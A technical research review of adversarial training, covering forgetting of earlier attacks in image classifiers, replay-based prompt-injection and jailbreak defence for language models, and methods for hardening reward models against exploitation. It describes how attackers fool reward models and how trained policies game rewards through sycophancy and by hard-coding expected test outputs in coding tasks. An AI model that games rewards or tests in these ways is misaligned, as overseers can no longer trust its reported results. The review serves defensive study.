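A third view is that the main drawback of adversarial training is lost resistance to earlier attacks, which tests of general capability do not measure. Developers harden the same model repeatedly as attackers invent new methods, and each round may undo part of the previous one. Experiments on image classifiers support this view when each round covers only the newest attack. Mixing older attacks into the training prevents most of the loss, but only for attacks the developers know about.

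### Stronger attacks, one at a time

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on a sequence of increasingly strong attacks. Lesson 0 used unaltered images, lesson 1 used one-step PGD, lesson 2 used two-step PGD, and so on. Every attack had the same limit on how much it could change each pixel, but more steps allowed a more careful search for a damaging change. Training moved to the next lesson when accuracy on held-out images had not improved for ten passes through the data.

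On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one network classified almost every image correctly under the six-step and seven-step attacks after lesson 7. During lesson 9, its accuracy under the six-step attack fell below 10%. Only the number of steps in the attack had changed, while the photographs and labels stayed the same.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is batch mixing, which builds each batch from equal shares of unaltered images and each attack so far. In lesson 7, an eighth of the images are unaltered and an eighth come from each of the attacks with one to seven steps. This is a form of replay that keeps the old attack programs rather than the old examples and reruns them on the current network. The table gives results for one network design. In the first column of figures, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack in the curriculum. The second column adds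 attacks from outside the curriculum, including PGD with up to 100 steps.

| Dataset and training | Attacks in the curriculum | Wider set of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, newest attack only | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, batch mixing | 79.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, newest attack only | 67.5% | 41.1% |
| CIFAR-10, batch mixing | 73.4% | 2.9% |

Batch mixing removed most of the forgetting on the house-number images, but the same network classified only 0.4% of them correctly under the wider set of attacks. The network had never resisted the stronger attacks in that set, so this failure isn't forgetting. On CIFAR-10, batch mixing even lowered accuracy under the wider set, which Cai and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the attacks in the curriculum.

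These results also make it unclear what the first network had forgotten. Near-perfect accuracy under a seven-step attack but zero accuracy under the wider set suggests a very narrow defence. In this version of PGD, each step moves a pixel by exactly $\varepsilon/k$, where $k$ is the number of steps. After six steps, the total change to a pixel is normally a multiple of $\varepsilon/3$, while after nine it is an odd multiple of $\varepsilon/9$. A network could learn to handle one set of values without becoming robust to the values in between, which is how Wong and colleagues explain catastrophic overfitting. If that happened here, the network forgot a defence specific to the six-step attack rather than general robustness.

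### When an easier attack follows a harder one

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, tested whether the order of attacks matters. On handwritten digits, a network trained against FGSM and then PGD still classified 96.5% of images correctly under FGSM. In the reverse order, accuracy under PGD ended at 2.6%. They suggest that an easy attack makes the network more prone to overfitting. Another possible reason is that PGD consists of several FGSM-like steps, so training against PGD also partly trains the network against FGSM, but not the other way round. Order cannot be the whole explanation, since the network in the 2018 experiment lost resistance to earlier attacks even though the attacks were getting stronger.

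Their remedy, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), is a form of pseudo-replay, which protects old defences without storing any old examples. Before training against a new attack, the developer saves a frozen copy of the network. During training, AIR makes two kinds of modified image from the new adversarial images. The first kind adds random noise and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases the image. The second blends two images from the same batch. Both the frozen network and the one in training classify the modified images, and the loss penalises any disagreement:

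$$L = L_{AT} + \lambda_1\big[D(X_{\text{noisy}}) + D(X_{\text{blended}})\big] + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $L_{AT}$ is the usual adversarial training loss on the new attack, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two networks' output probabilities differ. The last term keeps the new network's outputs similar for an adversarial image and its noisy version, and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

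The frozen network's outputs replace the missing examples. Different attacks on the same photograph produce images close to it, so a noisy version of a new adversarial image may resemble one from an earlier attack. Matching the frozen network's outputs on these noisy images should preserve some of the old defence.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after both stages of training. Joint retraining uses both kinds of image from the start.

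| Sequence | Tested on | Plain fine-tuning | AIR | Joint retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then FGSM | PGD | 17.1% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| PGD, then FGSM | FGSM | 60.2% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| PGD, then unaltered images | PGD | 15.2% | 41.2% | 44.9% |
| PGD, then unaltered images | Unaltered images | 83.6% | 77.0% | 72.6% |

AIR kept nearly as much resistance to PGD as joint retraining, or slightly more, but learned the second task less well than plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, its accuracy under FGSM was 27.5%, well below the 35.3% for joint retraining.

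The first sequence may exaggerate the forgetting, because catastrophic overfitting to FGSM could also have destroyed the resistance to PGD. The plain network's high accuracy under FGSM fits that explanation. But catastrophic overfitting cannot explain the second sequence, where the later training included no attack. A network that trained against PGD last had an accuracy of about 45% under that attack, so further training on unaltered images removed about two-thirds of the resistance. Clean accuracy improved, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the loss.

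### Forgotten attacks and attacks never resisted

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used four attacks that differ from each other more than FGSM and PGD do. One limits the total change to an image, another limits the change to each pixel, a third warps the image by shifting its pixels slightly, and the last alters its colours. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against the total-change attack for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it on each new attack for ten. The table gives its accuracy after each stage, including under attacks it had not yet been trained on.

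| Latest training | Clean | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel change | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Warping | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Per-pixel change | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Recolouring | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

In the warping column, accuracy was 2.1% at the first stage because the network had not yet learned to resist warping, and 3.9% at the last stage because it had learned and then forgotten. Developers could not distinguish these failures with a single test at the end, so they need to test each attack before training on it, immediately afterwards and again after later rounds. Clean accuracy rose from 80.9% to 90.4% over the same stages.

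One network can learn to resist all the attacks. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on whichever known attack did the most damage to each image, the final network had 57.5% accuracy under warping and 69.3% under recolouring. Forgetting depends on how similar the attacks are. Resistance to the total-change attack fell during training on warping but recovered during training on per-pixel changes, without any replay.

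A cheaper form of replay draws one known attack for each batch, choosing an attack more often when the network does badly against it. Dai and colleagues combined this with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises the distance between the network's output scores for an altered image and for the original. The idea comes from a bound. Let $d_i(x)$ be the greatest distance that attack $i$ can move the scores for image $x$. If moving the scores by one unit changes the loss by at most $M$, then the loss under attack $i$ is within $M d_i(x)$ of the loss on the unaltered image. The average losses under two attacks therefore satisfy

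$$|L_1 - L_2| \le M\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_1(x)+d_2(x)\big].$$

Reducing these distances should bring the network's accuracy under different attacks closer together. However, training measures the distances only for the attacks it uses, so $d_1$ can grow again if training stops using attack 1.

The next table compares fine-tuning with and without replay and the regulariser. Backward transfer, calculated here from the published accuracies, is in percentage points and covers the first three attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

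| Fine-tuning | Warping, just learned | Warping, at the end | Backward transfer | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 3.9% | −21.9 | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, regularised | 61.5% | 25.8% | −19.5 | 19.2% |
| Replay | 54.3% | 44.8% | −2.6 | 29.4% |
| Replay, regularised | 65.1% | 58.5% | −2.8 | 34.9% |

Replay prevented most of the forgetting, while the regulariser made little difference to backward transfer. The regulariser mainly helped by making the network more resistant to begin with. After training against the total-change attack alone, accuracy under warping was 48.2% with the regulariser and 2.1% without it, so the regularised network had less to learn from each new attack.

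### COPA and prompt injection

The image experiments don't establish that language models forget attacks in the same way. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) studied a sequence of prompt injections. In their main experiment, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 102 general cybersecurity pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response. They then trained it on nine prompt-injection variants in order of increasing complexity, with 30 updates for each.

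COPA stores 60 of the pairs it has seen in a replay buffer and gives priority to attacks that the model handles badly. For a prompt $x$ with safe response $y_s$ and unsafe response $y_u$, it measures the margin

$$m = \log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi(y_u \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probability of writing each response. A negative margin means that the model is more likely to write the unsafe response. Replay then works as follows:

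1. When a new variant arrives, COPA recalculates the margin of every stored pair, because training on the previous variant may have changed it.
2. It samples stored pairs with probability proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$, balancing the sample across variants. A smaller $\eta$ concentrates the sampling on the lowest margins.
3. It combines the sampled prompts with prompts from the new variant.
4. The model writes several fresh responses to each prompt, and an automatic judge gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one.
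5. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
6. Pairs from the new variant enter the buffer.

With $\eta = 1$, three stored pairs with margins of 2, 0 and −1 would have selection probabilities of 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. Favouring low margins saves computation, because replaying an attack that the model always resists has little benefit. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so if all the responses are safe, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the reward. The margin is an imperfect guide, though, because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. A pair with a long safe response may get priority even if the model would never write the unsafe one.

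Sood and colleagues compared this method with uniform replay, which chooses all stored pairs equally often, and with a version that used DPO instead of GRPO. Average performance is the mean defence success on all attacks seen so far, averaged over all training stages.

| Training | Attack success rate | Backward transfer | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, margin-weighted replay | 0.035 | +0.028 | 0.850 |
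| GRPO, uniform replay | 0.163 | +0.003 | 0.600 |
| DPO, replay | 0.335 | −0.231 | 0.626 |

The paper reports no run without replay, so we can't tell how much forgetting replay prevented. Replay isn't always enough, since the DPO version still forgot heavily. A possible reason is that DPO trains on fixed stored responses, while GRPO corrects whatever the model currently writes.

Margin weighting barely changed backward transfer but greatly improved average performance. Sood and colleagues conclude that, with uniform replay, the model lost resistance partway through the sequence. Backward transfer would not show such a loss if the model recovered by the end, because it compares only the first and last measurements for each attack.

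Three other defences given the same sequence all had negative backward transfer and attack success rates of 0.104 to 0.221. On Mistral and Qwen models, COPA's attack success rate stayed at or below 0.054, but backward transfer went as low as −0.052. The order of the variants may have helped, since Zhou and Hua found less forgetting when attacks went from easy to hard. Running the sequence in reverse would be a stricter test.

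COPA's tests of general capability showed no loss. Accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.310 on GPQA's science questions and from 0.332 to 0.340 on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA result means little because the undefended model already scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. If the researchers used all of them, the margin of error on the 0.8-point gain is about 1.2 points, treating the two scores as independent, so a loss of more than half a point is unlikely.

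Among the other defences, the lowest GPQA score was 0.136, well below what guessing would produce, so lost knowledge alone cannot explain it. The model probably refused many questions, or a filter blocked them, so this drop looks more like over-refusal than forgetting.

### What replay costs

Replay's clearest advantage is that developers can respond to a new attack quickly, because it usually takes less time than retraining from scratch. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, adding the fourth attack took 2.3 hours with replay alone and 3.4 hours with replay and the regulariser. Retraining from scratch took 13 hours with one random attack per batch and 61 hours with the most damaging attack for each image. The 61-hour network withstood all four attacks on 37.4% of images, slightly more than the 34.9% for regularised replay. On the two other datasets they tried, retraining from scratch also did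 better than fine-tuning.

When a fixed share of the training data is set aside for old attacks, each one gets fewer examples as the number of old attacks grows. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), which trains a detector of cyberattacks, fills each batch with 50% normal data, 20% new attacks, 10% variations on the new attacks and 20% old attacks. If that last 20% were split equally among ten old attacks, each would make up only 2% of a batch. In COPA, if the 60 stored pairs were divided evenly, each earlier variant would have only seven or eight by the time the ninth arrived.

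Removing attacks from the training pool once the model resists them saves space, but if later training makes an old attack effective again, the pool will no longer contain it. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a language model trains against such a pool, which levels off at about 80 items and is dominated by recent attacks by the end. COPA's recalculated margins could detect that an old attack works again, but only for pairs still in its buffer.

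*Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay helped language models retain earlier language tasks but severely harmed code generation. The paper did not involve adversarial attacks, but its results suggest that developers who add replay should recheck general capability.

Storing old inputs may also be impossible for privacy reasons, especially when attacks arrive in users' messages or documents. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, store only statistical summaries of the network's internal features. Their method adds a small component for each attack that determines how to combine a shared set of defences, and a second network selects the component for each image. After a sequence of five attacks on ImageNet, accuracy against each was 67% to 70%, compared with 57% to 59% for a method that replays stored examples. Peak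 training memory was 19 gigabytes, compared with 32.

These accuracies may be too high. AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, lowered accuracy only about as much as FGSM did (68.5% and 68.6%). The test images may not have been tailored to the defended network. An attacker who knew about the component selector could also try to make it choose the wrong component.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrain the defender from the original model in every round. An automated attacker searches for jailbreaks that work against the latest model. They then train the defender on all the successful jailbreaks collected so far, along with 20,000 ordinary conversations. This training can't overwrite the defences learned in the previous round, because it doesn't start from that round's weights. But every round has to teach all the defences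 again, and the developers must keep the jailbreaks. The experiment had only two rounds, so it gives little evidence of how the training and storage requirements grow over a long sequence.

### Attacks that developers have not found

All these remedies depend on someone noticing a new attack. Replay needs correctly labelled examples of the attack before the model can learn to resist it. Developers also need to know when one attack ends and another begins, so that they can save old examples or freeze a copy of the old network in time. AIR assumes the identity of each attack is known during both training and testing. Dai and colleagues define the defender's goal only for the attacks discovered so far, which they call the "knowledge set".

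Resistance to attacks outside the knowledge set can disappear unnoticed. In their experiment, the first network had 28.4% accuracy under the per-pixel attack without ever training against it. Fine-tuning on warping alone reduced this to 6.1%. When fine-tuning also replayed the total-change attack, accuracy was still only 14.4%, because the per-pixel attack was not yet in the knowledge set. Backward transfer would not record this loss, since it tracks accuracy under each attack only once the model has trained on it.

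An automated attacker can shorten the delay. *CoDeL* (2026) alternately trains an attacker and a defender on indirect prompt injections. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When the defender stopped learning, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the attacker was finding more effective injections. The fall to 3.2% doesn't rule out forgetting, because it measures success with the attacker's latest methods. An injection from the second round might work again in the tenth.

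*FORK* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping every earlier version of its attacker. Training draws opponents from all of these versions, and even the oldest has a small chance of being selected. The method improves a library of defensive skills without changing the model's weights, but *FORK* still warns that training against only the latest attacker can reopen old weaknesses.

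## Do reward models retrained on discovered attacks still judge ordinary responses well?

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them and add examples to the reward model's training data. In published experiments, reward models retrained this way are harder to fool, and their accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rises or falls by less than two percentage points. Most of the tests are too small, or too close to the training data, to rule out a loss of that size. Policies trained with the retrained models have sometimes been less helpful, but that can happen even if the reward model has forgotten nothing.

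### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

The difficulty in an automated search is to tell an undeserved high score from a deserved one without asking people. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. It trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores high and the second model scores low. Let $R_1$ be the target's score, $R_2$ the second model's score and $T(x)$ the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to prompt $x$. If $R_1(x,y)$ exceeds $T(x)$, the attacker earns

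$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

and otherwise it receives a large penalty. Scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1.5 on the target and −1 on the second model earns 11.5. A response that scores 1.5 on both, perhaps because it is really good, earns −13.5. The large weight is important. When the researchers weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

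Adv-RM keeps only responses for which the disagreement is far outside the normal range. It pairs each one with an ordinary response that scored above average, and marks the ordinary response as preferred. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrain on the combined set, and run the whole procedure twice.

Nobody checks the labels on these pairs, so some may be wrong. When the researchers attacked three large public reward models, human annotators agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. In the remaining cases they saw no difference or preferred the adversarial response. At the 79% rate, about 200 of the 1,000 training pairs would teach a preference that people don't share. The successful attacks were often crude, though. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers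 with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

A second reward model also can't reveal an error that it shares with the target. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduced in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoids this problem by starting from policies whose responses should be of known quality. One policy learns from the preference data as it stands and should write good responses. Another learns from the same data with the labels reversed and should write bad ones. To find a bad response with a high score, the bad policy proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens at each position, and REFORM picks the token $v$ that maximises

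$$r\big(x,[y_{<i},v]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi^-$ is the bad policy's probability for the token. The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. The same procedure in reverse makes the good policy write good responses with low scores. REFORM can therefore correct both undeserved low scores and undeserved high ones, while Adv-RM searches only for undeserved high scores. REFORM's search is approximate because the reward model scores unfinished responses but was trained on complete ones.

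REFORM builds its variants from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, about 2,100 pairs in one dataset and 3,750 in the other. It keeps only the variants that reverse the model's ranking, so each one moves the weights far more than the original pair would. Like Adv-RM, the main version of REFORM then retrains the reward model from scratch on the original and new data together.

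### What the retrained models gain

After two rounds of Adv-RM, the attack that had worked on nearly every prompt no longer succeeded. Training a policy on the new reward model is a more useful test. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* claims in its introduction that policy training can run for three times as many steps without reward hacking. The figure in its results section is two to three times, based on how many steps language-model judges continue to rate the policy better than it was at the start.

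In an experiment where a large reward model stood in for human judgement, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality that the policy reached, and mainly prevented the decline later in training. A developer who can recognise the best moment to stop would therefore gain little from it, but recognising that moment normally requires reliable judgements of quality, which are expensive. The full Adv-RM procedure also took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

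Policies did best when the reward model had trained on around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and worse when it had trained on more. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the attacker's responses resemble each other. This fits the pilot experiment by He and colleagues, in which extra examples based on two attack templates made a model more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks.

The researchers tested REFORM's robustness on changes that its own search had not produced. Another language model padded the test responses with unnecessary text, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalized or misspelled harmful words, and the researchers measured how much each change lowered the reward model's accuracy. In the ACL conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement of 35% to 45% across models including a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. If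 this means that the drop in accuracy shrank by that proportion, a ten-point drop would become about six points. The exception in the 2025 experiments was capitalization, where REFORM did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs

The Adv-RM experiments used RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have one better and one worse response. A reward model's score is how often it rates the better response higher, so guessing scores 50%. The chat category contains ordinary conversation, and "Chat-Hard" contains pairs in which the worse response is easy to mistake for the better one. The safety category covers harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. The reasoning category covers mathematics and code. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores.

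The table compares conventional training with Adv-RM. The margins are calculated by treating the two models' scores as independent and assuming the benchmark's standard sizes of 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 pairs.

| Category | Conventional | Adv-RM | Change in points | Unpaired 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.21% | 96.09% | −1.12 | ±2.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 61.18% | 64.04% | +2.86 | ±6.3 |
| Safety | 85.41% | 85.14% | −0.27 | ±3.6 |
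| Reasoning | 89.38% | 90.70% | +1.32 | ±2.2 |
| Overall | 83.29% | 83.99% | +0.70 | ±2.0 |

The chat category fell by four pairs and the safety category by two. None of the changes exceeds its margin. The results make a large loss of preference understanding unlikely, but they are compatible with anything from an overall loss of about one point to a gain of more than two.

A more serious weakness is that RewardBench was not a held-out test. The researchers saved versions of the reward models during training and chose among them partly by their RewardBench scores. This would have tended to discard any versions whose ordinary judgement had been damaged by the adversarial pairs, so a fresh benchmark might show a larger loss. The selection doesn't obviously favour Adv-RM over conventional training if both went through it.

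The evidence for REFORM is narrower still. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the Mistral reward models on 512 unaltered pairs held out from each of the two training datasets. Accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. These drops amount to three pairs and about nine pairs. The margin of error for each drop is nearly six points if the accuracies before and after retraining are treated as independent samples. They call the drop minimal, but a test of this size could easily miss a loss of three or four points.

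Both sets of test pairs also come from the same sources as the training data, so they can't show whether the reward model became worse at judging, say, mathematics or fiction. The claim in the 2026 version is likewise only that REFORM does not degrade quality "in distribution".

Pathmanathan and Huang also tested policies, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and to train policies with two algorithms. In the BeaverTails experiments, the responses were as readable as before and slightly less harmful. However, these tests measured "utility" by having Google's Gemini rate harmfulness. A policy could score well on that measure while becoming less useful for ordinary requests, so the results don't make up for the missing preference benchmark.

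### One kind of attack or several

Adv-RM and REFORM each generate adversarial responses with one search procedure. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested several kinds of training against several kinds of attack in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied reward models, retrievers (which search a large collection of documents) and rerankers (which sort the results). All three score texts, so the same attacks apply to them.

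Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it scores higher than the chosen one. The simplest introduces errors such as swapped letters and repeated words. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to find word replacements that raise the score. Masked swaps use replacements that another language model predicts would fit, so the result is more readable. Each attack takes up to 512 steps and tries up to 256 candidates at each step. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score goes up.

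Most of the defences add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a response $y$ and an altered copy $\tilde y$, the penalty is

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. If an edit raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, and if the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty. The penalty concerns only a response and its own altered copy. How the response compares with a different answer remains a matter for the ordinary preference loss, which may be why this kind of training interferes little with other judgements.

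PGD training alters the numerical representations of words instead of pixels. Paraphrase training pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase closer together. Combined training adds PGD to the penalties for simple errors, HotFlip edits and inserted sentences.

The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model at medium training strength. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 edits.

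| Training | Simple errors | HotFlip | Masked swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
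| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against a single attack protected mostly against that attack. The success rate of inserted sentences fell close to zero only when training included them, alone or in combination with other attacks. Resistance carried over better among the three editing attacks, since training on simple errors also made HotFlip attacks slower and less successful. Training rerankers on inserted sentences made them more vulnerable to simple errors, whose success rate rose from 94.2% to 96.2%, and the stronger versions of training on simple errors did not protect rerankers against inserted sentences.

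Combined training gave the best overall protection, but masked swaps still succeeded in 97% of attempts, almost as often as before, though they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. A weaker test would have made the training look more effective. For a retriever strongly trained against simple errors, the attack succeeded 9% of the time with 128 steps and fewer candidates per step, but 78% of the time with the full search.

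Tamber and colleagues say that models can become more robust without becoming less effective, and that combined training often makes them more effective. This is true of their search models. On a 100-point measure of how well search results are ordered, combined training raised the retriever's average from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. For reward models, the results vary with model size. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, in which the reward model must usually pick the best of four responses, and on PPE, a collection of human preferences. RewardBench 2 scores are not comparable with the RewardBench scores above, because guessing among four responses earns 25%.

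| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, no adversarial training | 65.3% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| 3 billion, combined | 65.1% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| 8 billion, no adversarial training | 70.3% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| 8 billion, combined | 71.4% | 64.2% | 67.8% |

The smaller model lost 0.4 points and the larger one gained 0.9. If the researchers used the full benchmarks, of roughly 1,900 and 16,000 prompts, the unpaired margin of error on the average is about 1.6 points, so neither change is convincing. Tamber and colleagues also trained 17 hardened versions of the smaller model, using different methods and strengths. These versions averaged between 62.7% and 64.3%, with eleven below the unhardened model's 63.3% and four above it. All 17 are compared with the same baseline, so an unusually good or bad baseline run would shift every comparison in the same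 direction, but a loss of several points would still have been visible.

The paraphrase defence shows why outside data matters. At medium strength, it had the lowest loss of any reward model on held-out pairs from the training sources (0.171, compared with 0.184 for the unhardened model), but it also had the lowest average accuracy on the two outside benchmarks. A developer who looked only at held-out loss would have picked it as the best defence for ordinary judgement.

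The hardened reward models also produced slightly better policies. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on each reward model and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the responses. They used two limits on how far the policy could drift from its starting point. The policy trained on the medium-strength combined model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% under the weaker limit, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% under the stronger one. A more strongly hardened reward model averaged 0.7 points lower than the medium version on benchmarks but produced policies of about the same quality. Small differences on preference benchmarks therefore may not matter much for the policy, at least when hardening makes the reward model harder to exploit.

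### Leaving the reward model unchanged

If retraining might damage a reward model, a developer can leave its weights unchanged and discount suspicious scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their method trains two models against a frozen reward model. A language model called the Hacker learns to write high-scoring responses, and a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise which of them scored highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The Hacker's reward also increases when the Auditor misses an exploit.

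The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations from just before the final score, rather than the response itself. These activations contain information that the score leaves out. Among responses scoring above 0.85, good answers averaged 0.91 and exploits averaged 0.89, so the score could hardly separate them. The Auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

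When the real policy trains, its reward is

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. The formula needs positive scores. If a suspect response scored −2, multiplying by 0.04 would raise its reward to nearly zero. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't fix a zero point, so a developer would have to choose a scale before applying the discount.

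The Auditor can forget earlier exploits as the Hacker changes its methods, so Beigi and colleagues replay up to 1,000 stored responses, favouring those that the Auditor still gets wrong. With a store of only 250 responses, the final policy cheated on 25.0% of coding tasks, compared with 18.4% with the larger one. Forgetting would produce this result, but the comparison does not prove that it caused the difference.

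The main experiments compare auditing with two alternatives, Adv-RM and a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B policies. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user instead of sticking to a correct answer. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Gaming is the share of coding tasks on which the policy cheated, for example by writing the expected test outputs into the program.

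| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Win rate against starting model | Gaming | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | n/a | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 66.2% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 64.8% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
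| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The win rates in the table come from the sycophancy experiment, where GPT-4o was the judge. Auditing reduced sycophancy nearly to its starting level and kept almost all the helpfulness that plain PPO had gained. Both retrained reward models also reduced sycophancy, but the policies trained with them scored 6 to 9 points lower on helpfulness than the plain PPO policy. In coding, all three policies solved nearly the same share of tasks.

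Freezing the reward model keeps its scores unchanged, but the policy learns from the discounted scores. If two good responses score 0.95 and 0.90 and the Auditor gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, then with $\gamma = 2$ their rewards become 0.61 and 0.73, which reverses their order. Beigi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between original scores and discounted rewards for good, high-scoring responses. It was 0.58 in the sycophancy experiment and 0.72 to 0.75 in the other two, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. The original scores in this group are close together, so small discounts can change the order, and some of the changes may be improvements. Still, an out-of-distribution transfer test of this defence should use the discounted reward, because a test of the frozen model would show no loss whatever the discounts did.

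The defence also depends on which exploits the Auditor was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padded answers, but one trained on either sycophancy or padding was little better than chance at detecting cheating in code.

### Why a less helpful policy may not mean a forgetful reward model

Helpfulness fell from 79.2 to 70.4. Training on the Hacker's responses may have taught the reward model to penalise exploits but made it worse at recognising helpful answers, so that the policy was then trained on less accurate rewards. Beigi and colleagues measured the policies but did not test the retrained reward models on a preference benchmark, so their results cannot confirm this. A policy's behaviour also depends on how large the rewards are, how long training lasts and how far the policy is allowed to move.

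The size of the rewards alone can make a difference. When training balances the reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose that the starting policy is equally likely to write a helpful response and an unhelpful one, and the reward model scores the helpful one 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy favours the helpful response by a factor of $e^2$, and so writes it 88% of the time. If retraining halves every score, the factor falls to $e^1$ and the share to 73%. The policy has become less helpful, although the reward model ranks every pair exactly as before and its benchmark accuracy is unchanged.

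The drop in helpfulness can be explained without forgetting in the reward model, because the table shows a similar drop when the reward model wasn't changed. PPO with a KL penalty and the original reward model produced a policy that scored 70.1 on helpfulness, compared with 70.4 for the policy trained with the retrained reward model. The two scores were also within half a point of each other for the Llama-2 and Qwen policies. Retraining the reward model did more than restrain the policy, though, because sycophancy was almost 11 points lower than with the KL penalty.

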